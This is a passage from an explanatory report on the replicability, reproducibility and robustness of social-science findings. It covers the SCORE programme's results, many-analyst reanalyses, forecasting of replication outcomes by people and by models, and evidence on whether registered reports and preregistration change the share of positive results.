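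*From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* (Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include leaders of several of these projects, puts the overall replication rate in the social sciences at about 50% and the size of the repeated effects at about half that of the originals. But most of the evidence came from experiments in psychology and economics, which are cheap to repeat. Much of social science relies on surveys, administrative records and comparisons between countries, and hardly anyone had systematically tested whether findings from such research replicate.

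### How SCORE went from 3,900 papers to 164

SCORE, the American credibility programme, covered this wider range. It aimed to find out whether people or machines can predict which claims will hold up, and it used replications to score the predictions. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part in the programme, which also reran original analyses and tried alternative ones. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 54 journals.

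The programme started with 27,407 papers from 62 journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. It drew 3,900 of them at random, balanced by journal and year, and extracted at least one positive claim from each. From the 3,000 papers in the first funding round, the coordinators randomly selected 600 for possible replication, because they could afford 200 replications at most. They left all 900 papers from the second round eligible. This made 1,500 eligible papers, and selection up to this point had been random.

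After that, the choice of studies depended on which ones volunteers could feasibly repeat. The coordinators first tried to match papers to researchers by hand, but this was too slow, so they circulated spreadsheets from which volunteers picked a study they had the skills and equipment to repeat. Some replications used new participants. Others relied on existing data that the original authors had not used, such as a later wave of a survey. For many of these, one person searched for a suitable dataset and another analysed it.

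Teams completed replications of 139 of the 600 papers from the first round. Teams signed up to replicate another 63 but did not finish, and 37 of those teams never really started. Covid disrupted some projects, reviewers rejected some designs, and other teams ran out of time. No team came forward for the remaining 400 or so papers. Time was short in the second round, so experienced contributors chose 25 papers they thought they could finish, and finished all 25. The programme never meant to replicate most of the 900 papers from the second round, so the fall from 1,500 papers to 164 looks worse than it was.

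Still, the final sample was not random. Psychology made up 24% of the 3,900 papers but 35% of the completed replications, while education and political science had smaller shares of the replications than of the papers. Studies that needed a lot of money or rare participants probably dropped out more often, which could have biased the replication rate in either direction. Two checks are mildly reassuring. The hand-picked papers replicated about as often as the others (48.0% against 49.5%). The team also excluded 17 positive claims whose replications had too few participants or too little power, and five of these had replicated. Including them would lower the success rate for claims by less than two percentage points.

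### What the SCORE replications found

Each team submitted its design and analysis plan to an independent editor and reviewers before collecting or analysing any data. The reviewers included an original author if one agreed. The team then preregistered the approved plan. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect of the original size.

Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) were again statistically significant in the original direction. But some papers contributed many claims, including more than a dozen from one study of 107 students. Because claims tested on the same data tend to have similar outcomes, Tyner and colleagues mainly report a figure that weights each paper equally, so each claim in a three-claim paper counts as one third. By this measure, 80.8 of 164 papers replicated (49.3%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 55%). For about 40% of papers, the replication showed no significant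 effect, and for nearly 10% it showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so for the typical finding that share fell from about 6% to about 1%. Four papers in five had a smaller effect in the replication.

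| Discipline | Papers | Replicated | Median original effect (r) | Median replication effect (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

This table is not good evidence for ranking the disciplines. Education's lead is based on 13 papers, and it would have ranked below psychology if two of them had turned out differently. Differences this large would often arise by chance if all six fields had the same underlying rate (p = 0.76). The similarity between the fields is more interesting, because psychology has had a worse reputation than its neighbours, perhaps partly because psychologists were the first to check their findings.

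Replications with new participants succeeded about as often as those with existing data (47.8% against 51.4%), but their effects shrank much more. The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with new participants, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data. The original effects in the existing-data group were smaller, which made them harder to detect again even when they had barely changed.

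SCORE's results may not apply to recent work, because the newest paper in its sample dates from 2018. The Center for Open Science suggests that reforms since then may have made findings more repeatable. SCORE cannot test this, and the replication rate showed no clear trend across the ten years the sample covers.

### Why the success rate ranges from 29% to 75%

In all these percentages, a replication counts as successful if its result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. This is the most common measure, but FORRT, a network that teaches open research methods, lists about fifty measures of whether a result can be repeated. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 of them to the SCORE replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

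One pair of studies in their data illustrates why. The original found a correlation of 0.17 among 189 people, and the replication found 0.05 among 855. Treating both as simple correlations, three of the measures give these results:

| Measure | A replication succeeds if | Result for this pair | SCORE papers that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | both studies pooled give a significant effect in the original direction | pooled r = 0.07, p = 0.02: success | 74.8% |
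| Statistical significance | the replication alone gives one | r = 0.05, p = 0.14: failure | 49.3% |
| Confidence interval | the replication's 95% interval contains the original effect | interval from −0.02 to 0.12, original 0.17: failure | 28.6% |

The pooled result is significant only because it includes the original study. Every original study was in the sample because it had a positive result, so it is not an unbiased estimate. If a journal would have rejected the original study without a p-value below 0.05, that study should not help decide whether the effect exists. The 74.8% is therefore best read as an upper limit.

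Under the confidence interval measure, a replication can fail because its effect differs in size from the original. If the 855 people had shown a correlation of 0.10, the result would be clearly significant and most people would say the finding had replicated, but the interval would end just short of 0.17, so the replication would count as a failure. A replication that found a much larger effect than the original would also fail. A poor replication, however, can pass easily. With only 50 people and a correlation of 0.05, the interval would run from about −0.23 to 0.32, which includes 0.17 and nearly every other value of interest.

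The significance measure is also flawed, because it treats p = 0.04 and p = 0.06 as opposite results. The researchers' own judgements offered little alternative, because they followed statistical significance almost perfectly. The 13 measures cover different sets of papers, from 108 to all 164, since many analyses do not produce the numbers that a given measure requires.

To summarize a whole project, Holzmeister and colleagues prefer the average size of the replicated effects relative to the originals. Low power in the replications does not bias this average, which reflects both failed replications and exaggeration in the findings that are real. If half of a set of findings replicate at 80% of their original size and the other half show no effect, the average relative effect is 40%. This seems the better summary for deciding how much to discount a published number. Someone deciding whether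 to build on a particular finding still needs to know whether the effect exists, and a large replication with a significance test is adequate for that.

### What a failed replication means

When a replication fails, the original result may have been a false positive. But the replicators may also have run the study badly, conditions may have changed, or the replication may have missed a real effect by chance. The original researchers have argued for each of the last three explanations, and the large projects provide some evidence on each.

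The 2015 psychology project soon drew complaints about bad replications. Gilbert, King, Pettigrew and Wilson (2016) pointed to a study that had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. They also noted that about 60% of studies replicated when the original authors had endorsed the replication plan, compared with about 15% when they had not. This gap could mean that the unendorsed plans were worse, or that the original authors were more reluctant to endorse tests of findings they doubted.

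*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2020) tested whether flawed replication plans explained why studies had failed to replicate in the 2015 project. It took ten studies from that project whose original authors had objected to the replication plans. Only one of the ten had replicated. Experts, including original authors, reviewed and revised the plans before data collection began. Several laboratories then ran both the 2015 version and the revised version of each study, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study. The median correlation was 0.04 with the 2015 plans and 0.05 with the revised plans, compared with 0.37 in the original studies, so revising the plans made almost no difference.

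Ten studies is a small number, and a review can fix only the flaws that somebody notices. But the result is consistent with SCORE, where every plan went through a similar review and about half of the papers still failed to replicate. Flaws in the replications are a more plausible explanation for failures in laboratory biology. The Brazilian teams very often had to depart from their registered protocols because animals and cells did not behave as expected or supplies did not arrive. The committee rejected every replication of nine experiments.

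Changed conditions are harder to rule out as the reason a replication failed, because no two studies are identical and a defender of the original can always find some difference. FORRT calls this the hidden moderator account and points out that it applies equally to the original study, whose result might also depend on a detail such as the brightness of the laboratory. If it does, the original claim was much too general. FORRT suggests asking whether any existing theory predicts that the difference should matter. Most psychological theories don't include age, so a defender who attributes the failure to older participants is proposing a new theory.

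*Many Labs 2* tested more directly whether effects depend on hidden local conditions. If they did, an effect should appear at some sites and not at others, but this generally did not happen. The effects that varied noticeably between sites were mostly the large ones that had replicated anyway, and only one of the effects near zero overall varied significantly. Whether people took part in a laboratory or online also made very little difference. These results do not rule out changes over time, because all the sites ran their studies years after the originals.

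There is a hint in SCORE's results that conditions do sometimes matter. If an effect is exactly zero, a replication will be significant in the opposite direction from the original only 2.5% of the time. Nearly 10% of SCORE papers produced such reversals, which is more than chance would explain even if every original finding had been false. Some of these relationships presumably run the other way in other countries or years, or under a slightly different analysis. A claim that reverses in new data does not hold generally, but it would also be wrong to call the original result a fluke.

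Replications miss real effects by chance more often than their reported power implies. Researchers usually calculate that power from the original study's effect size, and significant results tend to overstate the true effect. Suppose that a short walk really raises children's arithmetic scores by 0.75 of a question. With 80 children, the walking team from the earlier example can get a significant result only if it observes a gap of at least 1.3, so any significant result it gets will be far too large. A second team then reads that the gap is 1.5 and recruits 170 children, which would give 90% power if 1.5 were correct. Its real power is about 37%, so the replication will probably fail even though the walk works.

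Holzmeister and colleagues, some of whom ran the early economics project, say that this project and the 2015 psychology project were underpowered for this reason, and that psychology's 36% replication rate may understate the share of real effects. They recommend 90% power to detect half to two-thirds of the original effect. If the original result only just reached significance, this requires six to ten times as many participants as the original study.

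SCORE's replications had more statistical power than those of the early projects, but still not enough to detect small effects reliably. The median replication had 94.5% power to detect three-quarters of the original effect when it used new participants, and 83.7% when it used existing data. The typical effect, however, shrank by more than half. A replication with SCORE's median sample of 545 would detect a correlation of 0.10, the median in the replications, only about 65% of the time. This figure understates the power to detect real effects, because findings with no real effect also lower the median correlation.

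If the replications detected 90% of real effects, the headline rate of 49.3% implies that about 53% of the original findings were real. If they detected only 65%, it implies about 75%. SCORE's results are therefore compatible with half to three-quarters of the findings it tested being real, though the effects were often much smaller than first reported.

Chance misses of real effects cannot account for most failed replications. *Many Labs 2* had thousands of participants for each finding, and the project on *Nature* and *Science* papers had samples large enough to detect effects half the original size. Yet 46% of the findings in *Many Labs 2* and 38% of those from *Nature* and *Science* failed to replicate. In these projects at least, many of the original effects must have been either absent or too small for the original study to detect reliably.

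False positives are the best remaining explanation for a large share of the failures. In the 2015 project, original studies with p-values close to 0.05 replicated less often than those with very small ones, as one would expect if the weaker results included more flukes and more p-hacking. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* (2018) notes that the replicators copied the original designs, materials and analyses as closely as they could. A flaw that both studies share, such as a badly worded questionnaire, cannot explain why their results differ.

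One failed replication is still not conclusive evidence that a finding is false. Holzmeister and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the 2015 project, a failed replication lowered the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 6%, while a success raised it to 98%. The drop to 6% depends on high statistical power. Starting from the same 56%, a failed replication with 65% power would leave a probability of about 31%, which is too low to justify building on the finding but too high to reject it.

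### What a successful replication leaves open

A successful replication is good evidence that a result was not a fluke, but the result can still be misleading. For example, primary school children with bigger feet tend to read better, and replications will confirm this because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the original study and the replication may share a confound (an outside factor that produces the relationship) or a faulty measure, in which case both will give the same misleading answer.

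The walking study also has this problem if being outdoors, rather than walking, caused the gain. A second team that copies the procedure exactly will also copy the confound, even if it tests 1,000 children.

The risk of confounding is probably greatest for findings from existing survey data, because nobody assigned people to groups. In SCORE's replications of such findings, effects kept most of their original size, which suggests that the reported correlations are reliable. But a confounded correlation would also keep its size if the confound was present in both datasets.

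Close replication also repeats any bias in the original analysis. Holzmeister and colleagues note that most large projects reused the original analysis, so if it systematically overestimated an effect, the replication did too. Even the smaller effects that replications found may therefore be too large. Holzmeister and colleagues would like to see more conceptual replications, which test the same hypothesis with a different design or analysis, and more "multiverse" replications, which run many defensible analyses on an independent sample. For the walking team, a good conceptual replication would have one group of children walk in the gym and another sit in the playground. To meet Nosek and Errington's definition of a replication, the team would have to accept beforehand that finding no gain in the gym group would count against exercise as the cause.

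## Re-running analyses and predicting which claims will replicate

Replicating a study takes time because it requires collecting new data. Other checks use only the existing data or the paper, so they could be done within weeks of publication, or before it. Another researcher can rerun the original analysis or try a different one on the same data, and forecasters can read the paper and estimate the chance that its claim would replicate. SCORE tried these checks alongside its replications, so its results give some idea of how well they can substitute for new data.

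### Rerunning the original analysis

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, drew 600 of SCORE's papers at random and looked for the data behind each one. They searched the paper, online repositories and the authors' websites, then emailed the corresponding author. They obtained data for only 24% of the papers, and both data and analysis code for 20%. Political scientists had made data available for 54% of their papers and economists for 39%, but education researchers for only 3%.

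Where authors had shared nothing, analysts could sometimes rebuild the dataset from a public source such as a census. In all, they assessed 143 papers. They called a reproduction precise if every statistic matched the published one, and approximate if every statistic came within 15% of it and any p-value within 0.05. According to the Center for Open Science, 54% of the papers reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. Success depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with:

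| Materials | At least approximate | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Original data only | 73% | 43% |
| Dataset rebuilt from public sources | 38% | 11% |

The middle row comes from the accepted manuscript, whose other figures differ from the published ones by up to about three percentage points.

The standard for approximate reproduction is generous. If a colleague reran the walking study and found a gap of 1.3 questions instead of 1.5, with p = 0.06 instead of 0.03, the result would count as approximately reproduced even though it was no longer significant. When several analysts had tried the same claim, Miske and colleagues also counted the most successful attempt.

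The low rates in the last row are weak evidence of errors in the papers. Turning a census file into a table ready for analysis takes many decisions, and an analyst who guesses one wrong will get different numbers. The first row is a better guide to how often published numbers are wrong. Even with the authors' own data and code, 9% of papers failed to reproduce even approximately. Authors who share both may be more careful than average, so the error rate among other papers could be higher.

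An outsider could confirm only 17.5% of the 600 papers, because most of the data were missing. Readers cannot check a finding without its data, though the finding may still be correct. Journals can probably make more data available by requiring authors to share it. Miske and colleagues found data for 16% of papers from journals with no sharing policy, and for 66% from journals that required both data and code. Part of the gap may reflect customs in economics and political science, where such policies are most common. Among the 62 journals in the sample, the share requiring data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in mid-2025. Over the same period, the share that check reproducibility themselves before publication, which removes the delay in catching reproducibility errors, rose from 3% to 19%.

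### Trying other analyses of the same data

A paper whose numbers reproduce may still depend on one debatable choice. For SCORE's robustness study, Balazs Aczel and 490 co-authors took 100 papers and had at least five analysts test a claim from each on the original data, in whatever way they thought best. The Center for Open Science reports that 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.20. For the walking study, a reanalysis would have to find a gap between 1.35 and 1.65 questions to come within 0.05 standard deviations, and between 0.9 and 2.1 to come within 0.20.

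The analysts agreed more about conclusions than about numbers. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an unclear one in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. These figures may overstate how robust published claims are. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, a SCORE paper that compares the programme's measures, notes that the choice of claims for robustness testing depended partly on whether they had already reproduced.

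*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for 110 articles in leading journals. More than 85% of the claims reproduced, and 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction under reanalysis. More experienced teams found lower robustness, so the measured rate depends partly on who does the reanalysis.

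### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

Five analysts are too few to reveal the full range of defensible answers to a question. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every team received answers to six questions from an international survey, covering 31 countries between 1985 and 2016, and immigration figures for those countries. The teams first reproduced a published study that had used part of these data, then submitted a plan for their own analysis before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, which removed the usual reward for a significant result.

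The 71 teams that produced numerical results ran 1,253 models, no two of them identical. About 58% of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, 25% were significantly negative (more immigration, less support) and 17% were significantly positive. The conclusions diverged too. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 in total. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 held that these data could not test it. (The paper gives 23 out of 89 as 28.5%. It is 25.8%, so somebody probably swapped two digits, which is the kind of slip that a reproduction catches.)

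Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They catalogued 107 decisions that at least three teams had faced, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use, and had surveyed the researchers about their expertise and their views on immigration. The decisions and survey answers together left 95% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. They concluded that capable researchers with no incentive to distort their results still add a great deal of uncertainty through small choices they hardly notice making.

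Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, object that the estimates hardly varied. Nine in ten were within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. With tens of thousands of survey respondents, even effects that small can be statistically significant, so sorting the estimates by significance makes nearly identical answers look contradictory. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, adds that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since immigration might affect support for pensions and for housing differently, and that much of the variation was between models run by the same team. The teams had begun by reproducing a published study that also mostly failed to support the hypothesis, so Engzell thinks the project might count as a successful replication of that study.

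The critics are right about the estimates, which fairly consistently suggest that immigration has little effect on these attitudes. But Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) point out in *Reply to Mathur et al* that many teams concluded the hypothesis was correct despite the tiny effects. Most people remember a paper's conclusion rather than its coefficients. Someone who read one of the 23 supportive conclusions would have learned the opposite of someone who read one of the 54 rejections.

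There is still dispute over whether the researchers' politics affected their results. The 2022 paper found no link. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the same data and reported that pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 higher than those of anti-immigration teams, a large difference when nearly all estimates are so close to zero. They attributed about two-thirds of it to five modelling decisions. They argue that the earlier analysis missed the link because it adjusted for modelling choices, which are how a researcher's views would influence an estimate.

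Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reran this second analysis and got the same numbers. They then found that a coding error had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the pattern. Once they corrected the error, the link was no longer significant. The finding was reproducible but not robust. They could establish this within about six months because they did not have to collect new data.

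### What the spread means for one published estimate

A confidence interval accounts for chance in who took part in a study, but not for the different estimates that other competent analysts might get from the same data.

A rough calculation with the walking study shows how much this can matter. The gap of 1.5 questions has a standard error of 0.67, so the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 2.8. If other defensible analyses of the same scores would produce gaps with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two sources of error are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.67² + 0.5²), or about 0.84. The interval then widens to about −0.2 to 3.2, which includes zero.

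A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. With 8,000 children, the standard error would be 0.07 and the published interval would run from about 1.4 to 1.6, but the combined standard error would still be about 0.5. Disagreement between analysts therefore matters most in large datasets, where published intervals are narrowest and look most convincing.

Committing to an analysis in advance does not solve this problem. The immigration teams planned their analyses before running them and still disagreed. A registered plan keeps the false positive rate at 5%, but it is only one of many that a competent team might have written. Authors can report their result under a wide range of specifications, which takes much less work than recruiting 73 teams. Breznau and colleagues warn that this covers only the choices that one team thought of.

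### How people forecast replications

Forecasting is quicker still, because it does not require the original data. In the simplest method, a survey, researchers state the probability that each claim will replicate and the organisers average the answers. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if the claim replicates. Someone who puts the chance at 70% will buy at 55 cents, which pushes the price up, and the organisers read the market price as the group's forecast. Someone must still run the replication before the contracts can be settled.

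Group discussion is another method. The repliCATS project's *Resources for repliCATS participants* describes a process in which reviewers first judge a paper alone, giving a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate. They then see each other's anonymous estimates and discuss the reasons for them. The project combines the resulting forecasts mathematically.

Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers found some early evidence that laypeople, not only experts, can predict which social science studies will replicate, as described in Social Science Space's *What Does It Mean if the Public Is Decent at Predicting Replication* (2020). Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) later found a moderate correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, similar to the results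 of earlier markets. The correlation for survey answers was 0.26, with a confidence interval that included zero.

SCORE gathered human forecasts for 3,000 papers from two teams. Replication Markets used surveys and markets, while repliCATS used group discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* compares both sets of forecasts with 37 high-powered replications. Given one claim that had replicated and one that had not, each team rated the first higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the teams had to label each claim a success or a failure, Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%, compared with an expected 50% for a coin toss.

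People can evidently do better than chance, but 37 cases give only a rough idea of how much better. A forecaster who gets 73% of them right might have a long-run accuracy of about 57% to 85%. The Center for Open Science's press release gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, but these come from whichever scoring method gave each team its best result.

### How machines forecast replications

DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded SCORE, hoped for automated forecasts because a program could rate thousands of papers at little cost. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts. The methods included a prediction market with bots as traders, and others used measurable features of a paper or the structure of its argument. Because few replication outcomes were available, the developers designed the systems to predict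 human experts' judgements. The systems matched those judgements modestly well but could not separate claims that replicated from those that did not.

Later systems did better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition in which teams gave each claim a probability of replicating. The competition graded the forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over all claims. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. The center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* explains the baseline of 0.25, which a forecaster who knows nothing would score by answering 0.5 every time.

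None of the ten teams beat that baseline on the 132 claims in the first round. The organisers then released the outcomes as training data, and in the second round the best model from each of 15 teams beat the baseline on 130 new claims. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on these two rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. About 78% of the claims the models rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth.

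The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, so the models may partly have learned the peculiarities of one programme. The third round used 41 claims from a separate project on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of 15 teams beat the baseline, although 61% of the claims ranked in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% of those in the bottom fifth. The models could still rank claims, but their probabilities were too high, perhaps because fewer claims replicated than in the earlier rounds. Even these results somewhat overstate the models' performance, because the Center represents each team by whichever of its models turned out to score best.

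The Center wants scores consistently below 0.20 before it treats automated forecasts as a workable way to evaluate research. A forecaster could reach 0.20 by sorting claims into two equal groups, one that replicates 72% of the time and one that replicates 28% of the time, and assigning those probabilities. Such forecasts would help in deciding which claims to replicate first, but they would be a poor basis for rejecting claims outright, because more than a quarter of the claims in the lower group would replicate. Chandrashekar and colleagues likewise conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

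### Why one check cannot replace another

Reproduction and robustness were poor substitutes for replication in SCORE, where papers that passed one of the three tests were at best slightly more likely to pass another. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* gives correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between pairs of the three measures. Even at 0.30, one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in another. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because reproduction success influenced which claims went on to robustness testing. Forecasts by people and machines were little better as guides to replication, with a median correlation of 0.23.

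The disciplines also ranked differently on different tests. Education replicated best but had the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics replicated worst but had nearly the highest (70%). The samples were small, and the noise in single pass-or-fail results tends to weaken any correlation between them, so the underlying qualities may be somewhat more closely related than these figures suggest.

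The tests are still likely to disagree. If the walking study's result was a fluke, most of the other 23 specifications will probably show a gap too, because they use the same children. Conversely, a typing error can make the published number impossible to reproduce even though walking does help.

Effect sizes fit this explanation. In the reanalyses by Brodeur and colleagues, the median effect was 99% of the published one, whereas the median effect in SCORE's replications was less than half the original. The two projects covered different papers, so this is only a rough comparison. But if chance enlarged an effect in the original dataset, other analyses of that dataset will mostly show the same exaggeration.

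The quick checks are still worth running first, because there is little point in recruiting 1,000 children to retest a gap of 1.5 questions if re-running the analysis on the original data gives a gap of 0.2.

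## Whether preregistered studies and registered reports give different results

Re-running an analysis can expose a result that depended on one lucky choice. Preregistration and registered reports should keep many such results from being published. If they work, papers whose authors committed to a plan should report fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer p-values just under 0.05 than ordinary papers. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who collected papers of both kinds and compared their results.

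The evidence is indirect because researchers who count positive results don't know which hypotheses are true. In the worked example with 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, a field with fixed analyses gets 125 positive results (12.5%) and a field with flexible analyses gets 350 (35%). But the first field would also get 35% if 40% of its hypotheses were true. A gap between committed and ordinary papers could therefore mean that commitment removed false positives, or that the two groups of researchers tested different kinds of hypotheses. Researchers also choose whether to commit, so the groups may differ in other ways.

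### Registered reports against ordinary articles

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. They found that 96% of the ordinary articles reported full or partial support for the first hypothesis they mentioned, compared with 44% of the registered reports. The team had searched psychology and psychiatry journals for variants of "test the hypothesis" and drawn a random sample from 2013 to 2018, a method described in an earlier conference version, *Positive result rates in psychology*.

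A 96% rate of positive results is hard to explain innocently. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 90% power would support only 90% of them. If partial support counts as positive, a team that tests a true hypothesis with two independent measures, each with 80% power, will get at least one significant result 96% of the time. But reaching 96% overall this way would still require every hypothesis to be true. By contrast, studies with 90% power would produce the 44% rate found in registered reports if about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

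But the two groups came from largely different journals, and only three journals in the sample published both kinds of article. Journals that offer registered reports may have stricter standards for everything they publish. To address this, O'Mahony's doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), matched each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. It also counted every hypothesis, not just the first, in case ordinary articles tend to put a successful one first. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), itself a registered report, made a similar comparison in sport and exercise science.

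| Comparison | Registered reports / ordinary articles | Hypotheses counted | Supported in registered reports | Supported in ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 71 / 152 | First only | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony | 140 / 241 | All | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 10 / 59 | First only | 70% | 86% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 10 / 59 | All | 54% | 79% |

O'Mahony's rows cover fewer articles than the original sample because 129 articles had no identifiable hypothesis. The gap is 32 percentage points in the thesis and 52 in the earlier study, so differences between journals and the focus on first hypotheses probably inflated the earlier figure. A large gap remains, but O'Mahony and the other coders knew which articles were registered reports and had to make many judgement calls about what counted as a hypothesis.

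The sports study adds little evidence. Its ten registered reports contained 41 hypotheses, but hypotheses in the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, so the difference across all hypotheses is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) implies. When only the first hypothesis in each paper is counted, seven out of ten were supported in the registered reports and about 51 out of 59 in the comparison papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

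None of these comparisons can separate publication bias from p-hacking. Suppose 100 studies, none of them p-hacked, produce 44 positive results and 56 null ones. If all the positive results but only two of the null ones are published, 96% of the published results will be positive. In-principle acceptance alone would lower that share to 44%, because the other null results would be published too.

Quality ratings make it less likely that bad research explains the low rate of positive results in registered reports, though careless or underpowered studies do tend to find nothing. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study, led by Courtney Soderberg and Tim Errington, in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind in random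 order. They rated the question and method on eight criteria before reading the results, then the results and discussion on seven, and the whole paper on four.

Registered reports averaged higher on all 19 criteria. The difference was substantial for rigour of method, rigour of analysis and overall quality, but slight and uncertain for novelty and for whether the findings would inspire new research. The reviewers rated the methods before they saw any results, so their opinion of a null finding cannot have influenced those ratings.

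### Preregistration on its own

Ordinary preregistration, with no peer review of the plan and no promise to publish, has a much weaker record. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, is the largest matched comparison in psychology. It paired each of 193 preregistered studies with a non-preregistered one from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The preregistered studies had all earned a journal's preregistration badge or a prize from the Center for Open Science, and none were registered reports.

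The preregistered studies supported 69% of their hypotheses and the ordinary studies 68%. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.29 in the preregistered studies and 0.36 in the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The preregistered studies were better planned. Their median sample was 216 people, compared with 116 in the ordinary studies, and 55% of them based their sample size on a power calculation, compared with 23%.

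Van den Akker and colleagues conclude that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking, but their study could have missed a real effect. The 99% confidence interval around the 69% rate for preregistered studies runs from roughly 55% to 79%, so preregistration might have cut the rate by 13 percentage points without the study detecting it. The team also counted results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies it counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis, while for ordinary studies it counted every result not labelled as exploratory or as a check. Ordinary papers contain many minor results that did not need to be significant. Including them probably explains why the ordinary rate was 68% here and 96% in the comparison with registered reports, and it may have hidden a real difference.

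Larger samples in the preregistered studies could also have hidden a difference, because they detect more real effects, which would offset the drop in false positives from preregistration. The team adjusted for sample size and still found no difference. Publication bias is a more serious complication. Every study in the comparison had been published, and the $1,000 prize went only to researchers who published. Journals could still reject null results, so the share of positive results among published studies could stay high even if preregistration stopped all p-hacking.

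By contrast, an earlier comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found positive results in 64% of preregistered articles and 79% of ordinary ones, with median effects of 0.16 and 0.36 respectively. The preregistered group included registered reports, but only 16 of its 89 effects came from them, and the other 73 still averaged just 0.22.

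The ordinary articles in that comparison were a random sample from all of psychology. If preregistration is most popular in subfields where effects are small, a gap would appear even without any bias, and matching studies by topic should remove it. Matching may partly explain why the later study found no clear difference. It can't be the full explanation, because it changes only the ordinary group, whose median effect was similar in both comparisons (0.36 and 0.30). The medians for preregistered studies were further apart (0.16 and 0.28). The two comparisons seem to have included different kinds of preregistered study, and neither set is obviously more typical.

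Newer data from sports science fall in between. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 articles from 2024. Among those that stated a hypothesis, 45% of the preregistered articles reported full support for it, compared with 57% of the others. The paper calls this difference negligible because Cramér's V, a standard measure of association, was only 0.07. But V comes out low when one group is much smaller than the other, and only 134 of the 1,206 articles with a hypothesis were preregistered. Preregistered articles were nearly twice as likely to report no support at all (28% against 15%), which doesn't seem negligible. Most of them had changed their hypothesis or never registered one, so this comparison tests a very loose form of preregistration.

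### Registration with and without an analysis plan

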